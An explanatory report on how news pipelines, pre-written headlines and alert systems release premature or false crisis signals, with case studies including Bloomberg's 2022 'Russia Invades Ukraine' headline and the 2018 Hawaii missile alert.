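# Automated publishing pipelines and the risk of premature or false crisis signals

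## How crisis news is prepared, released and read by machines

Reporters write a story about a war or a market shock, a content management system (the database in which a newsroom keeps its stories) stores it, an editor approves it, and other software sends it to websites, phones, trading firms and AI assistants. This chain, from the draft to the reader's screen or a machine's input, is a publishing pipeline. Pipelines sometimes release wrong reports. A premature signal is a report of an expected event published before the event happens. A false signal is a report of a crisis that is not taking place, whatever the cause of the report, so a premature headline about an invasion is also a false signal when it is published.

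False reports are as old as newspapers, but trading programs that act on a headline within a fraction of a second are much newer. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text to write, summarise and answer questions, are newer still. They now draft some of the news and reword a larger share of it before it reaches readers.

To see where things can go wrong, suppose that Ruritania, an invented country, has kept troops on a neighbour's border for weeks, and that a news agency has the alert "RURITANIA INVADES NEIGHBOUR" ready to send.

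### Before the event

Newsrooms use pre-staged content, which is headlines, stories or recordings prepared before an event and stored ready for release, because it is hard to write well in the first minutes of a crisis. Maps, the history of the dispute and profiles of the generals can be finished days ahead, just as newspapers keep obituaries of living people on file. Agencies with financial clients also need to publish quickly. Roush (2026) quotes Erik Bucy and Milad Jalalian Ebrahimi of Nieman Lab, who write that a delay of even 30 seconds on a market-moving event could cost traders significant sums. The headline gains least from preparation, since an editor can type it in seconds, and it does the most harm if it is released by mistake.

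Under an embargo, by contrast, a source gives journalists real information early, on condition that they publish nothing before a set time. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which maintains the technical standards for exchanging news, describes embargoes as informal protocols that hold because both sides gain from them: a journalist who breaks one can expect the source to withhold information in future (IPTC, 2025). An attacker would not announce a surprise attack under embargo, so the Ruritania alert depends entirely on the newsroom's own controls.

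Those controls vary. Pangea CMS's *Save and publish content* describes a content management system in which a writer can mark an item as a draft or as ready for review, but only some of the services that use the system require an editor to review everything. Where such a rule exists, it creates a release gate, a point in the pipeline where a person must approve an item before it goes out. In Superdesk, another newsroom system, an editor can flag a story as embargoed, but Sourcefabric's *Superdesk Glossary* warns that the flag does not prevent anyone from publishing the story early. ApostropheCMS's *Guide to editorial workflows* covers a website system in which review and scheduling run independently, so an item that no one has reviewed by its scheduled time is published anyway. The big agencies run their own software, and these manuals don't show how Reuters or the Associated Press (AP) configure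 theirs.

### The status field

Once an item leaves the newsroom, the word "draft" loses its meaning. Agencies send stories to clients in a standard format, IPTC's NewsML-G2, and each item has a publication status. IPTC's *Publishing Status (G2)* lists three possible values:

- *usable*: the provider declares that clients may use the item;
- *withheld*: clients must not use it until further notice, though the provider can change it to usable later;
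- *canceled* (the standard keeps the American spelling): nobody may use it, ever.

If the sender leaves out the status field, the recipient's software must treat the item as "usable", although IPTC recommends filling the field in. Under the format's rules, an item sent by accident without a status is therefore ready to publish.

The embargo is stored in a separate field from the item's status. IPTC's guidelines include a sample story with the headline "Fed to halt QE to avert 'bubble'", about the US central bank ending its bond purchases. Its status is "usable", and only an embargo time and a note to editors hold it back. The older version of the format had an "Embargoed" status, listed in IPTC's *Status (NewsML 1)*, so a program had to check one field instead of the two it must check in the newer format. The separation is convenient because an item can be published once the embargo time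 passes, without a second message. Many client systems handle this properly. For example, BLOX Digital, whose software serves newspapers, gives embargoed AP stories a future start date.

None of the three values shows whether the event has happened. "Usable" means only that clients may publish the item. IPTC added a separate field for the event's status in version 2.35 of the standard, with the values scheduled, in progress, completed, postponed and canceled. An agency could add this field to its Ruritania material, though none of the values fits an invasion that is widely feared but not scheduled. The field would help only if the client's software checked it.

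### Release

An editor now releases the alert, rightly or wrongly. In a system like Superdesk, a single publishing action can send it to many places, because each subscriber, which may be a website or a mobile app, can have any number of destinations. A subscriber with no content filters receives every item the newsroom publishes. Push notifications reach phones at about the same time as the headline reaches the website.

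A Reuters alert is a short sentence in capitals with no story beneath it, according to Refinitiv's *Real-Time News* (2020), the manual for firms that buy Reuters news as data. The first few paragraphs of text usually follow 5 to 20 minutes later, and a fuller update 20 to 30 minutes after that. A reader who sees an alert about an invasion may therefore have to wait to learn who reported it and on what evidence.

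A machine-readable news feed carries tags and codes that let software act on the news directly. The Refinitiv feed labels each item with its type (alert, first story, correction and so on), a time to the millisecond, and codes for the companies and countries concerned. Stephen Gandel explained in Fortune in 2013 how trading programs of that period used such data. The news companies tagged individual words and scored them as good or bad, and the program added up the scores. A word like "invades" would score badly. Most programs, Gandel noted, responded only to particular kinds of news, such as the monthly jobs figures, which gives some protection against an unexpected crisis headline. The business has since grown, and LSEG, the London Stock Exchange Group, now offers news from more than 10,000 sources, with a machine-readable version designed for algorithms. AI trading agents go further than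 word-scoring, using a language model to read the news and market data and place buy or sell orders.

Meanwhile, other outlets and social media accounts repeat the headline, some crediting the agency and some crediting each other. Circular sourcing occurs when outlets cite one another for a claim that none of them has confirmed. News also reaches people through AI assistants. On 30 November 2026, the Associated Press announced a deal that makes its news available to users of Apple's assistant (*AP news is now available through Siri AI*, 2026). Apple offered such partnerships to more than 20 news organisations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* (2026). Users may get the assistant's own wording instead of the headline that an editor approved.

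When the agency learns that Ruritania has not moved, it cannot delete the alert from its clients' computers, so it sends a withdrawal notice, a message that the item was wrong and that nobody may use it. The notice appears in the feed as an item of type "deletion" with the status canceled. According to Refinitiv's manual, it removes the story from desktop screens, while the archive keeps both the story and the deletion. Corrections are more awkward because Reuters files a corrected alert under a new identifier. Refinitiv advises clients who want only the latest copy of a story to look for the story's identifier and keep the newest version. A client that does only this will hold both the wrong alert and the corrected one unless a deletion also arrives.

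Companies that republish news can also be unsure how to handle canceled items. In *Technical questions regarding News API integration*, on LSEG's developer forum, one client understood that it must remove every version of a canceled item from websites and caches, but asked for confirmation. It also asked about a "withdrawn" status, which is not one of IPTC's three statuses. When the AP announced its deal with Apple, it did not say how it would retract an answer that Siri had already given.

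### Programs that write the news

Automated writing began with templates. In 2014 the AP started using software to insert figures into prepared sentences for stories on company earnings, which let it cover roughly ten times as many companies each quarter. The *Los Angeles Times* used a program called Quakebot to do the same with earthquake notices from the US Geological Survey. Because a template only fills in the data it receives, it reproduces any errors in that data. In June 2017 Quakebot reported a strong earthquake off Santa Barbara that had struck in 1925, after the Survey sent out a mistaken notice while researchers were revising the old record. In Britain, the news agency PA Media ran a project named RADAR from 2018 until early 2026, in which journalists wrote data stories as templates for adaptation to local areas (Tobitt, 2026, *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing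 'red line'*).

Language models handle material that has no fixed form, such as a press release about a sacked chief executive. Reuters has gone furthest of the large agencies in using them. Its tool Fact Genie scans a company's press release and suggests alerts, which a journalist checks before deciding whether to publish. Chris Peters, who edits the agency's fast news, told Gupta (2025), in *From lab to newsroom*, that Reuters publishes about 100,000 business alerts a month with 250 to 300 journalists. He said Fact Genie reads a whole document in under five seconds, and the first alert often goes out within six. If both figures describe the same press release, the journalist has a few seconds at most to review the suggestion, and perhaps little more than one. That may be enough time to compare one number with the company's text, but not to find out whether an army has crossed a border.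 Reuters does not describe using the tool for that kind of news.

Reuters editor-in-chief Alessandra Galloni said in March 2026 that AI now also helps write "urgents", the opening paragraphs that follow an alert. She said a person looks at everything before it goes out, and that the tools are poor at deciding what matters. Ramachandran, in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, reports that 94 percent of major Reuters stories have AI bullet-point summaries, which journalists edit, and that 33 percent had summaries before the tool existed.

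Other agencies set different limits on AI. PA Media's editor-in-chief, Jack Lefley, told the same March conference that PA will not use AI to generate copy for its newswire. The French agency AFP takes a similar view. Its chairman, Fabrice Fries, told Chen that AI may assist AFP's journalism but not generate its content (*Human judgment must guide AI use in journalism, says AFP chairman*, 2026). The AP's position is closer to that of Reuters. Its journalists may use AI for headlines and story summaries, but a journalist must review every output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026).

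All of these policies require a person to check items before publication, but that person may soon have fewer chances to notice a mistake. Kunova's *Can a shared "language" for AI tools fix the newsroom's context problem?* (2026) reports that journalists now carry work by hand from one AI tool to the next, and that the AP and Reuters want a shared standard to connect the tools from newsgathering to publication. The standard would save tedious work, but it would also remove some of the moments when someone happens to look at the item. Many publishers also belong to no agency. Global News' *AI 'journalists' start to appear in Canada* (2026) describes a "Quebec correspondent" that covered several stories a day and seemed to have a glitch.

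### Four ways to get a wrong signal

The simplest case is accidental release, in which a human error or software fault publishes an item prepared in advance. For example, Bloomberg's website carried the headline "Russia Invades Ukraine" in early February 2022, almost three weeks before the invasion.

Intrusions and hoaxes are deliberate attempts to make the public believe a false report. The attacker may take over a trusted account, as hackers did with the AP's Twitter account in 2013, or invent a story and wait for others to repeat it. An attacker with the password to an agency's social media account can bypass its editors.

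Human misreporting is harder to catch because the report goes through the pipeline as it should. A source is mistaken, a reporter believes the source, and an editor approves the story. One example is the AP's mistaken report in November 2022 that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland.

AI invention means that a model produces a claim that its source material does not contain. It can happen before the release gate, in a draft whose error an editor then misses. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) recounts how *The New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation, in words he had never spoken. Invention can also happen after the last editor has finished, when a phone or a chatbot condenses an accurate story into an inaccurate line. Error rates for such summaries have been high enough to matter.

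Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. Quakebot's report of the 1925 earthquake involved no hoax or invention, and the program worked as its makers intended. It comes closest to an accidental release, with the accident happening at the Geological Survey. The cause still matters because it determines who could have stopped the report. An editor can catch a bad AI draft before publication but never sees the summary generated afterwards on a phone.

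### Market errors and crisis misperception

A false signal that reaches a market usually causes a brief error. Prices fall, somebody notices that the report is wrong, and buyers return because shares are now a bargain. Gandel reported that US shares fell within minutes of the 2013 hoax and recovered just as fast. Some people sold at the bottom and lost money for good, but everyone could see the mistake, and traders could profit by correcting it.

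Crisis misperception is a government's mistaken belief that an attack or other hostile act is under way or imminent. Unlike a market error, it does not show up in prices, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Officials who believe the false Ruritania invasion headline might put forces on alert. Ruritania would see those forces move and might respond with military measures of its own. By then, a withdrawal notice might do little, even if it corrects the market error within minutes.

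Governments are also much harder to fool than trading programs. A program may act on a headline alone, whereas a defence ministry can check it using satellites, radar, embassies and telephone calls. A decision to move troops also passes through people who will ask what else supports the report. A false headline can therefore easily cause a market error without misleading a government. The danger is greater when other sources are slow or ambiguous and officials mistake repetition for confirmation. For example, they might see the same agency alert on four channels, above a share index that is falling because of it, and not realise that all of this comes from one report.

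## Bloomberg's "Russia Invades Ukraine" headline, February 2022

The closest real counterpart to the Ruritania alert appeared on the website of Bloomberg, the financial news company whose terminals traders use around the world. At about 4 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 4 February 2022, Bloomberg published the headline "Live: Russia Invades Ukraine" at the top of its home page. Russia then had tens of thousands of troops near the Ukrainian border. The United States believed they could attack at short notice, but Russia denied planning to.

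Olga Lautman, an analyst who follows Russia and Ukraine, saw the headline and posted screenshots. She said she knew at once that it was wrong because her work meant she would be among the first to hear of an invasion. When she clicked on the headline, she got an error page, according to Business Insider's *Bloomberg has apologized for accidentally publishing a story headlined 'Russia Invades Ukraine'* (2022).

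Accounts differ on how long the headline stayed up. Lautman put it at about 30 minutes. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported 20 minutes in *Russian ambassador says Bloomberg publication 'Russia Invades Ukraine' "an outrage"* (2022). Martens and Martens (2022) reported at least 24 in *Bloomberg News Ran a False Headline, "Russia Invades Ukraine," for 24 Minutes*, a post on a blog critical of Wall Street. Bloomberg apologised a little over two hours after publication, according to The Express Tribune's *'Russia Invades Ukraine'* (2022). At least an hour and a half therefore passed between the headline's removal and the apology.

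Bloomberg said in a statement that it prepares "headlines for many scenarios" and that this one was "inadvertently published". It said it deeply regretted the error and was investigating the cause, but it does not appear to have published its findings. It was more open about a later mistake. Bauder (2024) reported in *Bloomberg apologizes for early story on prisoner exchange and disciplines employees involved* that in August 2024 Bloomberg ran a story on a prisoner exchange between the United States and Russia nearly four hours before the White House lifted the embargo, and later announced that it had disciplined the employees involved.

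In The Blind Spot's *WW3 Watch* (2022), the financial journalist Izabella Kaminska wrote that newsrooms usually put "do not publish" in the headline of a prepared story, so someone must have removed the warning. She proposed three explanations, a mistaken belief that the story was ready, sabotage by an insider, or hacking, and stressed that all of this was speculation. The error page suggests a more mundane cause. A person or a program may have activated a headline slot with no finished article behind it, and an empty slot might never have carried a warning.

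### Replies from Moscow and the United Nations

The Kremlin responded fairly mildly the next day. Dmitry Peskov, President Vladimir Putin's spokesman, said that the error "hardly was a provocation" and that there was no need to exaggerate it, since Bloomberg had apologised. But he also blamed Western statements, troop deployments and arms deliveries for tensions in which any spark was dangerous, according to TASS's *Kremlin spokesman slams Bloomberg's publishing error as dangerous*. On Monday of that week, he had accused American media of publishing deliberately false and provocative information about Ukraine.

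Other Russian officials were harsher. Anatoly Antonov, the ambassador in Washington, called the headline "an outrage". He guessed that Bloomberg kept such headlines ready to publish at the press of a button, which is roughly what Bloomberg had admitted. Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, described the incident as part of a global campaign against Russia. *UN on Bloomberg False Ukraine 'Invasion' Report* (2022), from Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, includes her remarks. It leaves out Peskov's remark that the error was hardly a provocation and instead quotes him on "irreparable consequences". A third state outlet, RT, ran a headline about Peskov's quip that people might now say "Bloomberg news" instead of "fake news". The headline survives on News Sniffer, which records changes to news articles.

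Asked whether the United Nations was concerned about such misinformation, deputy spokesman Farhan Haq did not criticise Bloomberg and said that all sides should avoid actions or rhetoric that could escalate the situation.

Moscow knew where its own troops were, so it could not have mistaken the headline for news of a real invasion, but it could have misjudged why the headline appeared. A Russian official who took it for a deliberate leak might have concluded that Western governments were preparing their publics for war. Peskov publicly rejected that reading, while Zakharova came close to endorsing it. Ukraine's government had the most reason to fear that the headline was true, but it could ask its own border guards. No report from that weekend describes a government putting forces on alert because of the headline.

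### Trading on the afternoon of 4 February

New York's stock exchanges close at 4 p.m., so the headline appeared at about the time share trading stopped for the weekend. Kaminska thought this probably limited losses, though she said a few funds might have lost money.

Share index futures, which are contracts on the later value of an index, trade until 5 p.m. on Fridays. Martens and Martens found that about 101,000 contracts in the E-mini S&P 500, which tracks 500 large US companies, changed hands at around 3:55 p.m. as the price plunged. They linked this burst of trading, by far the biggest of the day, to the headline. But 3:55 is five minutes before the time Bloomberg gave. They explained the gap by saying that Bloomberg publishes many headlines on its terminals before they reach the website. That is possible, but Bloomberg's statement mentioned only the website, and Lautman's screenshots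 came from the home page. Trading is also usually heavy just before the stock market closes. The evidence that the headline moved any price is therefore weak.

The real invasion on 24 February gives a rough idea of what was at stake. It wiped almost $200 billion off the value of Russian shares and about a third off the value of Russian government debt, according to *Investors suck nearly $200 billion out of Russian stocks during Ukraine invasion* (Ismail and Andrianova, 2022). A single unconfirmed headline would not have done that much damage, but traders who believed it for ten minutes in the middle of a working day could still have lost a great deal.

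Several things kept the headline from doing more harm. Anyone who clicked on it found nothing there. No other outlet confirmed the report, and readers could check rival sites or accounts posting from Ukraine. Marusyak, writing for the advocacy group Promote Ukraine, reports that social media users spotted the error before Bloomberg removed the headline, so screenshots of it spread along with doubts about it.

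These protections depended on where the headline appeared. A headline that leads to an error page looks broken on a website, but a headline with no story looks normal on a news agency's feed, where alerts go out before their text. A trading program that acts on the alert doesn't click through to check for a story. A signature proving that the headline came from Bloomberg would not have helped either, because Bloomberg did publish it.

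### The Financial Times and the European Central Bank, 2015

Two earlier mistakes show what happens when a prepared item is published while markets are open. On 3 December 2015 the European Central Bank was due to announce its interest rates at 7:45 a.m. Eastern time, and investors expected a cut. Nine minutes early, the *Financial Times* published a story saying the bank had left rates unchanged. At about 7:38 its markets account on Twitter repeated the claim, calling it a "shock decision". The bank then cut its deposit rate from -0.2 to -0.3 percent. These times come from Business Insider's *Financial Times publishes stunning, incorrect report on major monetary policy decision*.

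The euro rose from $1.0542 to $1.0611 on the false report, or about 0.65 percent, according to the AFP figures in Business Standard's *Mistaken FT tweet causes currency market flurry* (2015). Hartford Business Journal's *Financial Times gets market-moving story wrong* put the jump at 0.4 percent. The euro tumbled when the real decision came out. It later climbed above $1.08 because investors had hoped for more stimulus than they got, so anyone who bought on the false report and held on would have made money.

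The newspaper explained that it had written two stories in advance, one for each possible decision, and that an editing error had sent one out. "Automated feeds" put it on Twitter at the same moment, according to the correction that Talking Biz News reproduced. The editor therefore had no second chance to notice the mistake before the story reached Twitter.

Publishing early made the story more believable. Megan Murphy, who ran Bloomberg's Washington bureau and had earlier run the *Financial Times*'s, asked on Twitter whether someone had just broken an embargo. A reader who suspected a broken embargo would have taken the story for the real decision, published a few minutes early.

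The official announcement exposed the error within ten minutes, but there is no set time by which a false report of an invasion would be corrected. A denial from Moscow on 4 February would have settled little, because Moscow had been denying plans to invade for weeks, and it later invaded.

### Dow Jones and the sale of Apple, 2017

Between 9:34 and 9:36 a.m. Eastern time on 10 October 2017, minutes after the New York market opened, Dow Jones Newswires mistakenly told traders that Google was buying Apple for $9 billion. Apple was worth more than $800 billion. According to the text, Apple's late co-founder Steve Jobs had suggested the deal in his will. One headline read "DJ Google Says Yay". Dow Jones said that a technical error had released test data, told clients to disregard it and denied that the service had been hacked. Gizmodo's *Accidental Dow Jones News Report Claims Google to Buy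 Apple* reported that the chief executive, William Lewis, ordered a review.

Apple's share price barely moved, though the reports disagree on the details. AppleInsider reported a rise from $155.98 to $156.47 between 9:30 and 9:40, about 0.3 percent, and a later dip to $155.22. Gizmodo cited a report that the price had briefly reached $158, which would be a rise of about 1.3 percent, and thought trading algorithms were the likely cause. City A.M.'s *Dow Jones newswire reports false story on Google buying Apple* described the shares as mostly unmoved, probably because the claim was so outlandish.

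Algorithms could plausibly have done the buying, since a program that searches for one company's name, the word "buy" and another company's name would find all three in the headline, and might not compare the price with Apple's market value. But nobody has shown who bought, and a move of 0.3 percent so soon after the opening may have had nothing to do with the headlines.

The Bloomberg headline was a plausible report of the event that many people feared most that week. It lacked the absurdity that gave the Dow Jones item away, and no official announcement was due within minutes. Because the headline appeared on a web page at the close of trading on a Friday, Bloomberg avoided finding out how traders would have responded.

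### Should a crisis headline be in the live system at all?

Boing Boing's *Bloomberg News accidentally publishes its pre-written "Russia invades Ukraine" story* advised newsrooms never to put a pre-written story, or even a placeholder that means something, into the content management system. If a text in the system makes sense, they should "assume it will eventually be published".

Bloomberg had made a similar mistake before. In August 2008 it sent thousands of clients its prepared obituary of Steve Jobs, who died in 2011. The text was marked "Hold for release – Do not use", according to iTnews' *Steve Jobs' obituary mistakenly posted*. Silicon Republic's *Steve Jobs is still alive* (2008) reported that it apparently went out while someone was updating it in the content management system. The label was an instruction to people and did not prevent the software from sending the text.

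In November 2020, the French public broadcaster Radio France Internationale published about 100 draft obituaries, including those of Queen Elizabeth and Pelé, while moving its website to a new content management system. The error didn't require anyone to handle a particular story. The broadcaster took several hours to apologise and start removing the obituaries. By then, Google and Yahoo News had automatically picked up some, according to Star Tribune's *News site mistakenly runs dozens of VIP obituaries* (2020). Broadcasters have also aired recorded emergency messages by mistake.

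Newsrooms say they prepare material so they can publish quickly. The Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian media organisation, cited the BBC's explanation that outlets write obituaries in advance for this reason.

Speed is a weak reason to store a headline in advance, because a headline takes only seconds to type. A newsroom could keep the background material in its live system under a dull title such as "Ukraine explainer 3" and write the headline when the event happens. If the item were published by accident, readers would see an unexciting article about a border dispute. The drawback is that editors make mistakes when they type under pressure, and a large organisation may need separate headlines for its website, phone alerts and editions in other languages.

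A newsroom can also make its stored text obviously unfinished. iMediaEthics' *Dow Jones posts fake news about Google buying Apple* asked why Dow Jones had not used nonsense text for its test. In 2011 *The Washington Post* published its article on the writer Christopher Hitchens's death with placeholders such as "cause of death" still in it, which was embarrassing, but any reader could see what had gone wrong. Kaminska's "do not publish" label won't stop a release, as the Jobs obituary showed, but whoever receives the item can also see that it is a mistake.

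The risk of accidental publication also depends on how long a prepared item waits in the system. The ECB had a fixed time for its decision, so the *Financial Times* needed both versions ready that morning, and keeping them elsewhere until the last few minutes might not have prevented an editing error at the moment of release. Nobody outside Moscow knew the date of an invasion, so a headline about one might sit in the system for weeks, and any update, software test or migration in that time could publish it by mistake. The advice to keep prepared headlines out of the system is therefore strongest for wars and sudden attacks, where a false report could also do the most damage.

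### False or premature?

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, 20 days after Bloomberg's mistaken headline of 4 February. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that day that CNN and NPR had both run the banner "RUSSIA INVADES UKRAINE". At the time of Bloomberg's mistake, FITSNews' *Russia Invades Ukraine?* had remarked that the headline might be true by the time its own article appeared.

The headline was false when Bloomberg published it on 4 February, even though Russia later invaded, so it was a false signal as well as a premature one. Calling it premature assumes that people expected an invasion, and not everyone did. The United States was warning of an attack, while Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had recently said that the threat of war had not grown. If Russia had withdrawn its troops that spring, people would probably remember the headline simply as false.

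The *Financial Times* story never came true, because the ECB did cut its rate. A Russian report of victory never came true either. Soon after the invasion began, the state news agency RIA Novosti published an article by Petr Akopov, apparently written in advance for a quick win, announcing that Ukraine had returned to Russia. The agency withdrew it, but the Pakistani newspaper *The Frontier Post* had already republished it in English.

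## Missile warnings and standby messages sent by mistake: Hawaii, Taiwan and Radio Caroline

Emergency agencies and broadcasters also store messages for events that have not happened, and unlike most newsrooms they regularly rehearse with them. A rehearsal involves the warning text, the person who would send it and the software that would carry it. On 13 January 2018, a rehearsal in Hawaii led to a false missile warning on phones across the state, and the authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same system.

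### The Hawaii drill

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began preparing the public for a North Korean missile in April 2017. A missile would take about 20 minutes to arrive. After US Pacific Command, the regional military headquarters, alerted the agency, only 12 to 15 minutes would remain to warn people, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). Staff therefore practised often. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (2018), by Oliveira, the retired general who investigated for the state, records 26 successful run-throughs of the missile checklist.

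The agency regularly ran "no-notice" drills, which supervisors started without telling the officers on duty. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, also investigated. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, presented its early findings and said other agencies usually schedule drills in advance.

That morning the night supervisor decided to run a drill during the 8 a.m. change of shift, because a real warning would be hard to handle then, and mentioned it to the day supervisor. The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the departing staff and was not in the room when the mock call from Pacific Command came at about 8:05.

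The recorded call began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it used wording from a live alert, including "this is not a drill". Wiley said this departed from the agency's drill script. However, Oliveira recommended removing the phrase from the first step of the practice checklist, which suggests that the agency's own paperwork mixed drill and live wording.

The officer at the alert terminal later stated that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". His colleagues all understood that it was an exercise. He opened a drop-down menu that listed test and live messages together and chose "Missile alert", which went to the public, instead of "Test missile alert", which would have gone out internally. The software displayed the same confirmation prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and he clicked yes. At 8:07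 phones showed the message "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

Sending the message was the only part of the drill that officers did for real. The checklist that Oliveira reproduced had staff simulate sounding the siren, calling the counties and closing the steel doors, but it marked the step for activating the alert system "actual". Even in a drill done correctly, the officer went through the same login, menu and prompt as in an attack. The agency had also installed the software only in mid-December, and many staff considered their training on it inadequate.

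### A slip or a mistaken belief?

The officer may have clicked the wrong entry during a drill, or chosen the correct entry for an attack he believed was real. He refused to speak to FCC investigators. Wiley was therefore cautious about the officer's account, though he noted that the officer had correctly remembered the words "This is not a drill". The FCC's final report accepted that the officer believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards* (2018).

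The two mistakes need different remedies. Oliveira proposed that the software ask whether the user wanted to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". That question might have stopped someone who had clicked on the wrong line, but an officer who believed a missile was coming would have answered yes.

A second officer could have stopped either mistake. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that a second sign-off would have prevented the alert, since only one person in the room believed the threat was real. The state's wider review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), found that the software could not require two people's credentials and that not every shift required two people to send a missile alert.

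Oliveira placed more blame on the officer, who colleagues said had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The agency dismissed the officer, but managers had known about his record and still let him send a statewide warning alone.

Nobody further along the chain could catch the mistake. Mobile carriers relayed the alert within seconds, and McGinnis explained that the system does not let them question one. A few broadcasters did not pass it on, but only because they had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically. They were to change that setting, so the next missile alert, true or false, would reach more people.

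Many people believed the warning. Courthouse News reported that drivers reached more than 100 miles an hour on the way to highway tunnels, people climbed into manholes, and some sent relatives what they thought were their last words.

### Thirty-eight minutes

The agency learned of its mistake almost at once, when the officer's phone sounded the alert at 8:08. By 8:10 its director had told the governor and Pacific Command, which, unlike the public, already knew that nobody had launched a missile.

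The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12. According to Oliveira, the officer just sat there when a supervisor told him to cancel it, so a colleague took over his mouse. The cancellation stopped broadcasting and phone equipment from repeating the warning, so phones switched on later did not receive it. It did not remove the message from phones that already had it or send an "all clear".

Staff spent the next 15 minutes phoning county officials and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed their lines. A local television station's app announced the mistake at 8:19, and the agency posted a denial on Twitter and Facebook at 8:20. Governor David Ige shared it at 8:24. He said he could not do so earlier because he didn't know his Twitter password.

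By then a real missile would have landed. Someone who received the warning at 8:07 and knew the official estimates would have expected impact at around 8:20, when the agency first denied the threat. Many people who did not follow the agency online probably learned that the alert was false because no missile arrived.

Staff did not meet to discuss sending a second alert until 8:27. Alerts need an event code, a label for the type of emergency, and staff had none ready for a false alarm. They also wrongly believed that they had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national alert gateway. They reached FEMA at 8:30 on the second attempt, and everyone agreed on a code within 45 seconds. At 8:31 an official logged in to write the correction, which phones received at 8:45.

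The mistake about FEMA delayed the correction by only a few minutes. The longer delays were the 15 minutes between the cancellation and the meeting, and the 14 minutes between logging in and the correction. Oliveira's timeline puts the drafting and sending at 8:32, and neither his report nor Wiley's presentation explains why another 13 minutes passed before the correction went out.

Hara concluded that the delay happened mainly because there was no system for responding to a false alert. The agency's planners had already noticed that the missile checklist needed an "all clear" step. Oliveira found that the delay would not have happened if the agency had written one in the preceding two months.

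### What Hawaii and the regulator changed

The agency added a faster cancellation process on the day of the alert and put an "all clear" option in the menu on 24 January. It also wrote a template for correcting false alerts, suspended its missile drills, and required two officers to validate every alert and test.

On 10 April, the FCC published its final report. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) lists 11 recommendations to state and local agencies, including separating live alerts from tests, using specific wording in the confirmation prompt and having a written procedure for false alerts. The FCC also told agencies to keep phrases such as "This is Not a Drill" out of tests, and to issue corrections through the same system that sent the false alert.

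States could ignore these recommendations. In July the FCC made a binding rule that broadcasters must report a false alert to it within 24 hours of learning that they have transmitted one, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*. The rule helps the regulator learn about mistakes, but a 24-hour deadline is far too long to help people sheltering from a missile.

### NHK's alert three days later

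At 6:55 p.m. on 16 January, the Japanese public broadcaster NHK announced on its app and website that North Korea had probably launched a missile. It said that the government was telling people, through its J-Alert warning system, to shelter indoors or underground. NHK corrected the report at 7 p.m., according to Bloomberg News' *Japan broadcaster joins Hawaii in issuing false missile alert* (2018). NHK had not carried the alert on its television channels, but it broadcast an apology on the evening news.

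The NHK staff member who sent a false missile alert had meant to send a different news flash, according to the Inquirer's *Japanese public TV says staffer sent missile alert in error* (2018). NHK had prepared the missile alert for a possible emergency. The broadcaster said several people usually check an alert before it goes out, but this did not prevent the error. They may have checked the flash the staff member intended to send. Checking the text protects readers only if the software then releases the approved text.

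NHK corrected its false alert in five minutes, while Hawaii took 38, even though Hawaii's staff knew of their error within a minute. NHK's app carries news flashes of any kind, so NHK could write a correction and send it as another flash through its normal process, without choosing an emergency code or consulting another agency. A photograph from the time shows the correction, "The flash of North Korea’s missile launch was a mistake," on a phone directly above the false report. The false alert also went out minutes before a scheduled news programme, when the newsroom was presumably busy. NHK did not say whether it had prepared a correction in advance.

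The harm is hard to compare. NHK's disaster service had 300,000 followers, but NHK did not know how many saw the alert or took shelter. Most of the complaints came from people who had learned of the mistake from the correction. This is a real drawback of correcting widely, but a small one compared with leaving people in shelters.

NHK's advantage did not always lead to a quick correction. Shortly after midnight on 27 December 2019, its website reported that a North Korean missile had fallen into the sea east of Hokkaido. NHK told iMediaEthics (*Japanese public broadcaster claimed North Korea launched missile in a training error*, 2019) that someone had pressed the wrong button during an emergency news drill and published the test bulletin. NHK said it had corrected the bulletin "immediately", but The Japan Times (2019) reported that the correction came about 20 minutes later.

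NHK's 2018 error happened when a staff member picked the wrong item during ordinary work, and its 2019 error happened during a drill in which staff had access to a button that could publish to the public. The 2019 bulletin was less frightening because it reported a missile that had already landed at sea and did not tell anyone to take shelter.

### Taiwan's drill captions

On 20 April 2022, viewers of the 7 a.m. news on Taiwan's Chinese Television System (CTS) saw captions reading "New Taipei City hit by Chinese missiles" and "Banciao Railway Station under attack". Another caption reported a magnitude 7 earthquake. Russia had invaded Ukraine eight weeks earlier, and many people in Taiwan feared that China might one day attack.

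CTS had filmed a disaster drill video for New Taipei City, with captions written by the city's fire department. The station told the Taipei Times (2022) that its caption software takes text from a file at a stored location. The video's producer had changed that location to the drill script and did not change it back after recording on Tuesday, so the software put the script on the news on Wednesday morning. By the time CTS discovered the mistake at 7:49, the captions may have been on air for up to 49 minutes.

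In Hawaii an officer clicked through a prompt, but nobody at CTS chose to release the captions, which appeared because a setting was wrong. An editor who had to approve new captions might have had nothing to approve. Checking the system before the programme, or having somebody watch the screen, would have been a better safeguard. Wong Po-tsung, the spokesman for Taiwan's broadcasting regulator, the National Communications Commission, criticised the station for airing the morning news without checking that its systems were in order.

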